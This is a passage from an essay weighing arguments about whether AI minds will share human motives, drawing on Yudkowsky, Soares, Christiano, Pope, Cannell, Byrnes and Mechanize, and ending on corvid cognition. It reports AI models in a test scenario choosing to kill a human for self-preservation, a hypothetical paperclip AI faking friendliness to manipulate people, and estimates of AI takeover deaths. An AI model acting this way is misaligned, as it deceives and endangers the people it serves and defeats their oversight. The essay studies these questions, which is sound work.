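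Counting convergences within AI raises a similar difficulty. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) lists 14 design features that were each invented at least three times by different research groups. One is attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. The paper compares attention with the camera eye, because both gather information selectively, and concludes that similar problems have few workable solutions whatever the material. It also calculates that convergence is about 50,000 times more intense in AI than in biology, relative to the number of lineages. That figure is so high largely because the calculation divides the AI cases by about 20 research groups and the biological cases by millions of species. Research groups also read one another's papers and hire one another's staff, so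 they are far less independent than squid and vertebrates.

In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) suggest that living and artificial minds may share "a relatively narrow landscape of viable solutions" and so converge on similar behaviour and representations. They label this as speculation. They also say that AI systems develop under different pressures from living things, and that some similarities among AI systems may have trivial causes, such as shared training data.

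Michael Levin, one of the two, also co-wrote *Cognition spaces* (2026) with Solé and Seoane, which gives some reason to doubt that the landscape is narrow. The paper maps natural, artificial and hybrid systems by features such as the complexity of their computation and development. Existing systems form clusters with large empty regions between them. For systems without neurons, Solé and colleagues argue that most of the empty space represents designs that neither evolution nor engineers have yet produced, and they expect some of these to become possible. The clusters may therefore reflect where evolution happened to go, and engineers can start from somewhere else.

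*The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis*, a blog post by Noetic Engines, proposes the boldest version of this view, that any system with enough computing power will develop the same general form of intelligence. Its evidence is that crows, octopuses and ChatGPT all behave in ways people can understand. But ChatGPT learned from human writing and human reactions, as the post acknowledges, so its behavior gives the hypothesis little support.

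### Who claims that motives recur

The strong claim has fewer defenders, and they have made it about aliens. *Aliens visiting Earth will be just like humans, scientist claims* (Sample, 2010) reports that Conway Morris expected extraterrestrials to share human failings such as greed, violence and a tendency to exploit others' resources. In his talk *Predicting extraterrestrials* (2011), he argued that life on Earth is an excellent guide to alien nervous systems, intelligence and even consciousness. Schulze-Makuch also expects alien civilisations to share some human patterns of behaviour. In Air & Space's *The Science of Aliens, Part I*, he predicts that any advanced species would be social and would probably have predatory ancestors.

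| What recurs | Who claims it of living things | Who extends it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities (weak claim) | Dennett, Powell, Conway Morris | Noetic Engines; Pezzulo and Levin, as speculation |
| Mechanisms (middle claim) | Minsky, Solé and Seoane, Conway Morris | Solé and Seoane, *The Information-Theoretic Imperative*; Pezzulo and Levin, as speculation |
| Motives (strong claim) | Conway Morris, in Sample's report; Schulze-Makuch, for some social behaviour | none of these authors |

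Some of the evidence for shared motives shows only shared behaviour. Conway Morris says that leaf-cutter ants share the human capacity for disgust, on the grounds that both species avoid sources of infection. But an ant could do that without feeling anything like disgust. Similarly, aliens who took our resources might want them only as a means to some other goal, not out of greed.

The strong claim is still reasonable for evolved aliens, whose ancestors would have had to find food, avoid danger and reproduce. A creature that cared about none of these would probably have left no descendants. Current AI systems have no such ancestors, so someone who expects them to share our motives has to show that training favours those motives too.

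## The view that evolved minds share motives AI has no reason to have

Bostrom accepts much of the case for familiar motives in aliens but denies that it applies to machines. An intelligent alien would have evolved, so Bostrom would not be very surprised if it cared about food, temperature, injury, disease, predators or the protection of its young. If it came from a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, worry about its reputation and resent those who take a share without contributing. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree".

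The motives on Bostrom's list are broad, and an alien could have all of them without caring about the particular things we care about. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky, the old science fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect-like monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have assumed that a creature with any kind of brain would find her attractive. A real alien might well want a mate, but of its own species. Similarly, an alien's loyalty to its own group would not protect us if we were outside that group.

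Bostrom's comparison is about final goals. An AI might still guard its power supply as a means to some other end. Like the orthogonality thesis, the comparison concerns only what is possible. Bostrom went further in claiming that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than one with humanlike values. This was a natural view in 2012, when many people imagined programmers writing a goal into the machine. Developers now train networks instead, and a goal that is easy to state may not be a likely result of training. To show that AI will probably lack our motives, someone has to explain where ours came from and why AI has no similar source.

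### Predicting people without feeling for them

Yudkowsky gave such an explanation for sympathy in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009). He starts with the problem of predicting other people. A brain is so complicated that nobody could work out how it functions by watching from outside, as we might with gravity or a car. But each of us has a very similar brain, which we can put into roughly the state we think the other person is in to see what it does next. Yudkowsky calls this empathy, by which he means only a method of prediction. He connects it with mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it.

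Sympathy goes beyond prediction, because someone who feels it is happy when another person is happy and hurts when they hurt. Yudkowsky suspects that it began among relatives. A mother who winces when her child winces will help the child in all sorts of situations, including many that no specific instinct covers. Evolution might instead have given her an abstract desire for her relatives to get what they want, but then her brain would have needed some definition of wanting. Sympathy required little beyond the machinery for mirroring other people, which already existed.

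The same feeling was also useful among allies who traded favours. Vampire bats do one another a single, specific favour by donating blood. But a person who is pleased when friends are pleased will do them favours of every kind, and a person who is upset by their anger will avoid provoking it.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI could do without both empathy and sympathy. We can't rewire our brains at short notice, but a computer can devote some of its hardware to a separate model of a person, which may work quite differently from the AI's own mind. He imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and is still too weak to ignore humans. It would learn which actions make people cooperate, as we might learn which levers to pull on a machine. It might smile at us if smiling helped, but our happiness would matter to it only as a way of getting more paperclips.

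He allows that a significant fraction of intelligent alien species might have sympathy, since mirror neurons evolved once and could evolve again. The others might trade with us and keep treaties because they feared reprisals, but they would never be our friends.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the argument in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They apply it to gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its connections to reduce its errors. The network doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it can't learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. They compare people who expect AI to have human feelings with someone who has studied only living arms and expects a robot arm to be soft and full of blood. A robot arm doesn't need blood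 because it runs on electricity.

Yudkowsky and Soares are not very hopeful about aliens either. A species that was good at mathematics before it began to live in large groups might have evolved to favour relatives by their exact degree of relatedness, 50% for one and 12.5% for another, without developing a general warmth that could extend to strangers. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about creatures like us. They still think such kindness is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI.

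Language models support what Yudkowsky said about prediction. They start with random connections instead of a humanlike brain, yet they become very good at predicting what people will write. They fit the rest of his account less well. His paperclip-maker has its own goals and uses a separate model of humans, whereas in a chatbot the network that learned to predict people also produces the replies. This is closer to the shared machinery that he thinks led to sympathy in humans. We therefore can't assume that a chatbot's model of people is separate from whatever guides its own behaviour, though this doesn't show that chatbots feel sympathy.

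There is also a dispute about how much special machinery sympathy requires. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that empathy arises naturally in a brain that learns to predict its own rewards. One argument of this kind is that my being happy is similar to someone else's being happy, so if the first motivates me, the second will tend to as well. *Against empathy-by-default* rejects that argument on the grounds that the two situations are not very similar, and that brains often attach different feelings to situations that partly resemble each other. For example, a hungry animal doesn't feel fed when it watches a rival eat. An AI could acquire empathy without our ancestry if empathy comes from learning about rewards, but if empathy needs machinery of its own, the AI's training would have to build it.

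### Soares on niceness

An AI without our ancestry might still come under social pressure. Perhaps a young mind that is rewarded for treating other agents well, and penalized for treating them badly, will usually come to care about them. Soares set out the evidence for this view in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) before answering it. The evidence is that people can often detect those who cheat or only pretend to care, who do worse as a result, and that sociopathy has not taken over the human population, as it might have if caring about others were simply a handicap.

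Soares replies that other things could do the job kindness did for our ancestors, which was presumably to help them form alliances and win trust, and so have more children. A reputation for honesty can also win trust, as can a mind that others can inspect, and two would-be allies might even merge into a single agent. He is right that trust doesn't require kindness, but some of these alternatives could themselves produce social motives. Bostrom points out that an agent whose goals are visible to others might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, because partners who could verify the change would then agree to deals they would otherwise refuse. This agent would have acquired a social motive without evolving. It would still not be compassionate, and it would have no reason to make the change for the sake of anyone too weak to offer it a deal.

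Soares next argues that even if an AI wins trust by adopting some of its partners' goals, its kindness could differ from ours in many details, such as how many of those goals it adopts, how patient it is, and which kinds of cheating it notices. In humans, these details depend on our ancestors' circumstances, and they would probably be very different in a very different mind. Soares gives the example that power corrupts people. A slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a slightly different way, and nobody would know to guard against it. How much this matters depends on how closely an AI's kindness must match ours to benefit us.

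Soares largely shares Yudkowsky's view of where human empathy comes from. He adds that an AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, or might have several separate parts that together do what pain does, so the same incentives could teach it something other than empathy. He offers this as one example of how a different design can respond differently to the same training, not as proof that AIs will lack empathy. Humans came to value kindness for itself, although it began as a means to having more children. Soares expects AIs to turn means into final goals too, but different means and in a different way.

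Finally, Soares thinks that an AI might lose whatever kindness it had once it began to examine its own motives. It might notice, for example, that it is kind to people in front of its camera and indifferent to people far away. It could remove the inconsistency by caring about everyone or by caring about no one. To show that a weak tendency can prevail, he compares this with a person who enjoys sneering at an opposing group but has a slight doubt about it, and who eventually thinks it over and stops. But this person becomes kinder, so the comparison shows that the outcome of reflection is hard to predict and gives no reason to expect that reflection usually destroys kindness.

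Readers argued about the same problem under a later post by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). One wrote that an AI that started with any kindness would steer its own reflection to stay recognisably kind. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that the process need not seem wrong to the mind going through it. People sometimes reason their way to moral views that horrify others, and are content with the result. The first commenter's hope fits Bostrom's claim that agents protect their final goals, but the claim supports that hope only if kindness is already a final goal, and is definite enough for the AI to notice when it is losing it.

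### Curiosity without the feeling

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an intelligent mind needs to find useful information but does not need to feel curious. Curiosity may seem necessary because a mind that never investigated anything would learn very little, but a mind could decide what to investigate by calculating how useful the information would be.

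Suppose an agent doesn't know which of several states *s* the world is in, and let *p*(*s*) be the probability of each. Let *U*(*a*, *s*) be how well things turn out if it takes action *a* in state *s*. The value of learning the state is what the agent can expect if it chooses after learning it, minus what it can expect if it chooses now:

Σ*p*(*s*) maxₐ *U*(*a*, *s*) − maxₐ Σ*p*(*s*)*U*(*a*, *s*)

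For example, suppose an agent sees an odd patch of earth with a 1% chance of hiding treasure worth 500 coins. Digging costs 10 coins. If the agent digs without knowing more, it will lose 5 coins on average, so it should walk on. If it could first learn whether the treasure was there, it would dig only when it was, and would gain 4.9 coins on average (1% of 490). The information is therefore worth 4.9 coins, and an agent with a metal detector that costs one coin to use should use it, whether or not it enjoys finding things out.

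One might object that real life seldom supplies such figures, and that curious people make discoveries because they look into things for no particular reason. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that evolution has already built rough odds into our curiosity. We are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious when we wake up about whether our hand is still attached. An AI could study past discoveries, learn what kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating, and set aside time for them as a policy. It might do this better than we do, since students often find the physics of lightning dull even though it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

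They treat boredom the same way. An agent that doesn't know which option is best should try several before settling on one, but it doesn't have to get tired of anything. They imagine a superintelligence that cares only about eating the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying new recipes, then make the best one for the rest of time.

| The work | How humans do it | How another mind might do it |
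|---|---|---|
| Predicting other people | Imagining ourselves in their place | Building a separate model of them |
| Keeping allies | Sharing their joys and pains | A reputation for honesty, or goals that others can inspect |
| Finding useful information | Curiosity | Calculating what the information is worth |
| Trying new options | Boredom and a taste for novelty | Exploring until further search stops paying |
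| Learning from mistakes | Pain and disappointment | Changing its predictions about what works |

Much of the evidence for convergence concerns the left-hand column. In Dennett's terms, finding out useful information may be close to a forced move for an intelligent mind, while felt curiosity is only one good trick for doing it. This is a strong objection to inferring motives from abilities, but the alternatives in the right-hand column are only possibilities, and they may be unlikely. The full calculation covers every state and every action, which is too much for any real mind, so real minds need shortcuts such as animal curiosity. An AI might learn a different shortcut. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an AI rewarded early on for exploring could develop drives of its own, and that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake. They expect such drives to be messy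 in different ways from ours.

They also consider whether an AI without curiosity would choose to acquire it because curiosity is enjoyable. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It could correctly predict that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be glad of the change afterwards. But it would also predict that the change would lead to fewer cubes, so it would refuse. Similarly, we would refuse a pill that made us care only about titanium cubes, even if we knew we would be glad afterwards that we had taken it.

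This is a good argument that a mind without curiosity has no reason to add it, but a mind that already valued discovery for its own sake would have the same reason to keep doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. That makes sense if the AI values curiosity only as a means, but if curiosity is one of its final goals, it has no more reason to remove it than the cube-maker has to give up cubes. Their argument therefore leaves open which motives an AI will start with, which depends on training.

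### Christiano on the many causes of kindness

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, thought Soares and Yudkowsky were far too confident. In a comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he asked only about tiny amounts of kindness, where kindness meant spending some share of one's resources to help weaker agents get what they want. He thought humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on this, while Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He found it odd to be so confident that AI will be a million times less kind than the one intelligent species we know.

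Christiano anticipated the objection that we single out kindness because humans happen to have it, and then treat it as universal. That objection would be fair against someone who predicted that AIs will love art because humans do. But our interest in kindness doesn't depend on our being kind, since any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will be kind to it. He also thought that natural selection would hardly act against a disadvantage as small as a millionth, so we can't settle the matter by asking whether kindness is advantageous.

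Yudkowsky had listed about ten features of our history that made humans kind. By Christiano's account, they included our need to trade favours, our inability to track favours and kinship exactly, our use of empathy to understand others, and religion. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky concluded that such a long list was unlikely to recur, and gave evolved aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and AI almost none. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that nothing guaranteed humans would have so many features that promote kindness, so if we can easily find ten in humans, other minds probably have some too, though not the same ones.

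The two conclusions differ because they rest on different assumptions about how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten possible causes of kindness, and each has an independent 20% chance of being present in another kind of mind. If kindness requires all ten, the probability is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If any one of them is enough for a little kindness, the probability is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Christiano's reading is more plausible for tiny amounts of kindness, because the effects of the listed features seem to have added together. For example, a human who had never heard of religion could still feel sympathy for a friend.

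The calculation also assumes that each cause is present or absent independently of the others, which is doubtful for AI. An AI has no relatives, tribe or childhood, so it lacks several of the causes of human kindness at once. Christiano replied that AI has possible causes of its own, since developers train it to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward it for treating them well. That training might produce only kind behaviour and not kind motives. But because it might produce both, the lack of human causes doesn't by itself justify odds near zero.

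Christiano found one of the opposing arguments compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness when our ancestors were not clever enough to replace it with calculation, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. He thought this would matter only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage in training. Another reader was persuaded about aliens and raised the estimated chance that they would be kind to somewhat more than 5%, but still thought AI systems were unlikely to be kind, for roughly the reason Christiano found compelling. It is reasonable to treat the two cases differently, because humans are a sample of one from the class of evolved minds, so human kindness is stronger evidence about aliens than about AI.

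### Soares on the many ways of caring

Soares answered that even an AI with some concern for weaker agents might do us no good, because it could care about what people want in many different ways. It could go by what they say they want, what their choices suggest, or what they would want after long thought. If it granted people's wishes, only those who worded theirs most carefully would survive. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares expected an AI to make these choices differently from us, with results not much better than killing everyone.

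He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might spend five dollars to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same money could also eventually teach them the meaning of friendship. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would want to teach it about friendship too, instead of simply fulfilling its desires.

Christiano thought that ordinary kindness was more sensible than this. When people try to help a creature and see that it hates their help, they try something else. He imagined a weaker species that can speak clearly and wonders whether humans will murder it. To spare its members, humans would only need to care a little and listen to what they said, even without a correct theory of what is good for them. Soares replied that he was worried about a more gradual change, in which creatures with inconsistent preferences could agree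 to every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

Christiano is more persuasive than Soares about survival, because wanting to stay alive is among the easiest human preferences to recognise. Soares's objection is stronger against the hope that a slightly kind AI would give us a good future. Two other commenters added reasons for caution. One hated factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not have minded a future without chickens. The other asked why an AI with a trace of kindness could not also have a trace of cruelty, such as a taste for power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about us in ways that conflict with what we want, and denied only that it would be completely indifferent.

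Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Soares had guessed that people would end up dead, though he wasn't sure he would put the chance above 90%. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards the idea that an unfriendly AI might keep humans alive and alter them to suit itself. He thought Christiano's argument supported at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, because some concern for existing creatures might be a common result when a mind's drives form haphazardly.

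## The view that training narrows the range of AI minds

If an AI's starting motives depend on its training, it matters how many kinds of mind can come from training. Some writers think the number is rather small. They argue that only a handful of learning methods produce powerful minds, and that those methods resemble the brain's, so the size of mind design space is irrelevant.

Quintin Pope, later Belrose's co-author on the reply to counting arguments, made this case after hearing Yudkowsky on the podcast Bankless. There Yudkowsky repeated his picture of humanity as a tiny part of a giant sphere of minds, and added that people are like cars of the same make and model, painted in slightly different colours. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023) calls this picture "extremely misleading".

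### Thin surfaces in a large space

Pope's objection starts from a fact about data. A square photograph 100 pixels wide is a list of 10,000 brightness values, so we can treat it as a point in a 10,000-dimensional space. Nearly every point in that space looks like static. If we photograph a clock with a single hand from the same spot at different times, the pictures all lie along one curved line, because they differ in only one number, the angle of the hand. Mathematicians call such a line, or a surface with more dimensions, a manifold. Its intrinsic dimension is how many numbers we need to locate a point on it.

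Real data almost always cluster on manifolds that take up very little of the surrounding space. Pope expects powerful minds to cluster this way too, both those that arise in universes like ours and those that people could build soon. He pictures their distribution as a hairball of thin strands with vast gaps between them.

Nobody has a large collection of powerful minds to check this against, so Pope also argues from how brains and AI systems learn. Both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning to direct what they have learned. Pope says AI researchers were mostly looking for whatever worked well on language, not trying to copy the brain. They also tried many alternatives, including networks that edit their own connections, but most did not work very well. This is evidence of convergence, but the search wasn't fully independent of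 biology, because the researchers were already using neural networks.

One reader accepted Pope's geometry but thought Yudkowsky's picture still held. If minds vary along 40 dimensions and humans differ along only three, humans still occupy a tiny part of the manifold. Even if each of the other 37 dimensions allowed only two settings, there would be 2^37 combinations, or about 137 billion, and humans would have one of them. The manifold could therefore be tiny compared with mind design space and still consist almost entirely of minds that don't share our values.

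Pope answered that the data matter more than the design of the learner. Most of the data available for training powerful AIs come from human writing, and training on them had already produced surprisingly humanlike behaviour. He thought AIs could therefore resemble us along the dimensions that matter for values without copying every quirk of the brain. That may be right, but it depends on which dimensions the data determine, which we can't infer from the thinness of the manifold.

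### Two experiments on trained networks

Pope cites two experiments to show that little can vary once developers have chosen a learning method and a body of data. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, researchers joined parts of networks that they had trained separately. Such networks usually encode the same input in different-looking ways, because each starts with random connections. The researchers got round this by describing each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs. If *e*(*x*) is a network's internal activity for input *x*, and *a*₁ to *a*ₖ are the reference inputs, the description is the list

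sim(*e*(*x*), *e*(*a*₁)), …, sim(*e*(*x*), *e*(*a*ₖ))

where sim depends on the angle between two patterns of activity. Rotating all the patterns together leaves every angle unchanged. If one network's code is roughly a rotated version of another's, their lists will nearly match, and a second half that has learned to read one network's lists can read the other's without retraining.

The result is good evidence that similar training on similar data produces similar representations. It provides little evidence about motives, because two chess programs could represent the board identically while one played to win and the other to lose.

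The other experiment, in *Low Dimensional Trajectory Hypothesis is True*, used an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Researchers trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by adjusting only 40 numbers. Each of the 40 moved the whole set of parameters in a fixed direction:

θ = θ₀ + *v*₁*d*₁ + … + *v*₄₀*d*₄₀

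Here θ₀ is the list of starting parameters, *d*₁ to *d*₄₀ are the directions, and training changes only *v*₁ to *v*₄₀, so every network this method can produce lies on a surface with at most 40 dimensions. Pope expects ordinary training, which adjusts all the parameters at once, to be less restrictive but still to reach only a tiny part of the space.

The restriction to 40 directions is looser than it sounds. The researchers found the directions by first training the network in the ordinary way and recording how its parameters moved, so the directions already contained much of the information about the solution. Writing down 40 directions in a space of 30 million dimensions takes about 1.2 billion numbers, and a different task could require different directions. The experiment also used a network that sorts photographs, which has no obvious motives to compare.

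Pope's case about motives rests more on the data. Yudkowsky often asks how anyone could get an AI to make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to its cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope replies that nobody could raise a child to care only about copying a strawberry either. In his view, developers can give a model a tendency roughly to the extent that they have data demonstrating it. They have many examples of people acting on human values and almost none of people duplicating strawberries. If he is right, the orthogonality thesis could be true of possible minds and still be a poor guide to trained ones. But he is describing tendencies in behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. A reader added that the strawberry stands for any task that requires new science, and people want advanced AI partly for such tasks.

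### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell, the founder of the computing company Vast.ai, had reached a similar view from neuroscience. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) opposes the evolved modularity hypothesis, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised. On their account, the mind is a "crowded zoo" of specialised programs, each evolved to solve a particular problem, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. Cannell thinks that people acquire nearly all their mental skills through one general learning method, and that the genome supplies the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout for the brain and a small library of simple circuits.

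If a human mind is mostly many different programs that evolved for our ancestors' problems, engineers building AI would have no reason to recreate them. But if it is mostly a general learner plus experience, engineers who find the same learning method and use similar data could end up with similar minds.

Cannell cites an experiment, published in 2000, in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex and began to work like it, though less well. Similarly, some blind people who find their way by echoes process the clicks mostly in regions that sighted people use for vision. Cannell also argues that the genome is too small to hold a detailed plan of the brain. It could specify every connection among a thousand neurons, but a human brain has about 100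 trillion connections.

A reader objected that the same brain regions do the same jobs in most people, that damage to one region can destroy a particular ability, such as recognising faces, and that many newborn mammals can already do complicated things. Cannell replied that brain damage would destroy learned skills as well as innate ones, so face blindness doesn't favour either theory. He also said that small or short-lived animals rely more on innate circuits because they have less to gain from learning. This is reasonable, but it implies that evolution can build in complex behaviour when that is advantageous.

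*Modularity is the Bedrock* (2026) argues more generally that no problem-solver is universal, so a learner needs built-in biases suited to each kind of problem, and engineers should build specialised modules that work together. Pope's favourite counterexample is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers developed it for language, but with almost no changes it can also learn to recognise images, process audio and navigate games. One design can therefore suit many of the problems people care about, even if none suits every possible problem.

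*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) identified the general method as approximate Bayesian inference, or revising the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. Cannell claimed that evolution found this method "multiple times" and that AI researchers worked out much of it in the 1990s. On this view, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and a system's intelligence depends mostly on how much computation goes into its training.

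Vertebrates may not be good evidence that the same method evolved separately, because crows and apes may both have inherited it. In his 2015 post, Cannell gave a central role to the basal ganglia, which select actions and direct information between other parts of the brain, and noted that all vertebrates have them. Octopuses would be a better test because they are invertebrates.

Cannell calls the width of mind design space "completely irrelevant", largely because he thinks training on human text partly copies human minds. He does not conclude that AI will be safe by default, and in the discussion he put the chance of doom at perhaps 5% to 10%.

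### The same learner with different rewards

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks Cannell and Yudkowsky may both be right, about different things. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2022), he suggests that only one practical learning method may lead to general intelligence, but that this method might produce an enormous range of minds.

Byrnes's evidence for a single method includes cases in which AI researchers invented something and later found that the brain arguably already used it. One is temporal difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward it can expect from each situation. When it moves from situation *s* to situation *s*′ and receives reward *r*, it calculates the error

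δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

and adjusts *V*(*s*) to make the error smaller. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to rewards that come later. The rule works in the same way whether *r* comes from food, from company or from a growing pile of paperclips. A brain and a machine could share this entire method and learn to pursue completely different things.

Byrnes therefore expects that giving the same brain-like learner a thousand different reward functions could produce a thousand wildly different sets of desires. The resulting minds might behave alike for a while because of instrumental convergence. He also expects that unless developers are careful, they will choose rewards unlike those of any human or animal.

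Byrnes thinks human rewards come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out much like an untrained network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals and rewards. Cannell thinks the innate part is fairly simple. He argues that an infant that seeks information and tries to keep its options open will soon discover that its parents' beliefs affect what it can do, and so will learn to care about status. Byrnes thinks the desire for status is innate. He expects humans to have about 30 separate social reactions, and guesses that Cannell would say five.

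If Cannell is right, engineers could supply the necessary rewards more easily. But in replies that Byrnes included in the post, Cannell agreed that human altruism probably depends on innate social instincts, and that much of the remaining research is to reverse-engineer and test them. So even Cannell doesn't expect a general learning method alone to produce human altruism.

Byrnes has since argued in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that researchers neglect this part of the problem. He gives the example of a penalty for lying, which sounds like a good idea. In practice it is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad one, because it applies only when someone catches the lie. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

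Byrnes's objection is strong against inferring shared motives from a shared learning method, but weaker against Pope, who also relies on shared data. A language model learns a great deal about human behaviour before training with rewards begins, and this may affect its motives. How far the objection applies depends on how much of the model's character comes from the later rewards.

### The dispute with Mechanize

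This debate resumed in November 2025, when Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They had a stake in the debate, since critics had told them that their work would destroy the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, and that it will be just as hard to predict what a trained AI will want. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network. Training an AI is therefore more like bringing up a child than like natural selection. A child raised where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

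Pope made much the same point about evolution in 2023. One of his readers replied that developers will be in evolution's position once an AI leaves its training data and keeps learning in the world, because they will have chosen the reward mechanism but not what it ends up rewarding. The moneylending example has another weakness, which follows from Byrnes's argument. It varies a child's culture but not the child's inborn drives, so it can't show what the same upbringing would do to a learner without those drives.

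The two sides also read the same incidents differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour that they think point to "alien drives". In one example, set in a scenario that Anthropic invented, several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. In another, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are distinctly human and fit a theory of human drives better. The list is weak evidence for either theory. The behaviour does look human, but instrumental convergence predicts self-preservation in agents with almost any goal, and a model could pick up Nazi slogans from its training text without having a Nazi's motives.

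Friendly behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares discount it because developers train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues say that, by the same reasoning, we would suspect a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of trying to poison us. However, we trust the colleague partly because we know a great deal about other people, and the two sides disagree about whether that knowledge carries over to AI.

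The essay's title criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's theory for making no testable predictions about present systems. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, which goes through the essay claim by claim, agrees that predictions of doom are credible only if they follow from a theory supported by evidence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence now doesn't refute a logical argument that it will come. This reply fairly defends the argument's logic but gives no reason to accept its premises, and experiments on present systems could test the premises about how training forms motives.

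Barnett and colleagues also point out that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. Another commenter on the forum thought the argument about alien preferences was a distraction. The commenter wrote that if a single human became superintelligent, the risk of disaster would also be high, because that person would have preferences the rest of us don't share, and probably selfish ones.

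## The evidence from crows and other birds

Crows and their relatives are the best-studied case of intelligence that seems to have evolved separately from ours. Their family, the corvids, has about 120 species, including ravens, jays and magpies. Researchers know much more about what these birds can do than about how they do it or what they want.

In *The Mentality of Crows*, Emery and Clayton (2004) argued that corvids and apes solve hard problems with the same four mental tools: causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and prospection (thinking about the future). In their view, the two groups evolved these tools separately because they faced similar problems, such as finding food that spoils and keeping track of relationships in a large group.

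### Hidden food

Much of Emery and Clayton's evidence comes from western scrub jays, which hide food and return for it hours or days later. They prefer crickets to peanuts but won't eat a cricket that has gone bad. In laboratory tests, they looked for perishable food soon after hiding it and for longer-lasting food after a long delay. They evidently remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. In another experiment, the jays learned only after hiding their food that crickets decay faster than they had expected. They then went for the peanuts, which shows they could apply new information to an old memory.

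Emery and Clayton also tested how jays protect food from thieves. Hand-raised jays hid food either alone or in front of another bird, and later recovered it alone. Jays that had once stolen food themselves moved their own food to new places, but only if another bird had watched them hide it. Jays that had never stolen didn't move theirs. Conditions at recovery were the same whether or not another bird had watched, so the former thieves must have remembered whether they had been watched.

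Emery and Clayton suggest that the former thieves used their own experience to imagine what the watcher might do. But stealing might have taught them only that food disappears when another bird has seen it hidden, and they could follow that rule without imagining another bird's point of view. Researchers can try to tell these explanations apart by varying what the watcher can see. In one such test, birds preferred to hide food in a dark part of the cage when another bird was watching. This somewhat favours Emery and Clayton's explanation, although birds that just preferred dark places when in company would do the same.

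Jays may also plan for future needs. According to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025), scrub jays stored food in places where they expected no breakfast, but Canada jays did not in a similar experiment. Eurasian jays seem able to store food they will want later even when they have just eaten their fill of it. Sceptics answer that these species evolved to hide food, so the skill may not extend to anything else.

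### Planning in ravens

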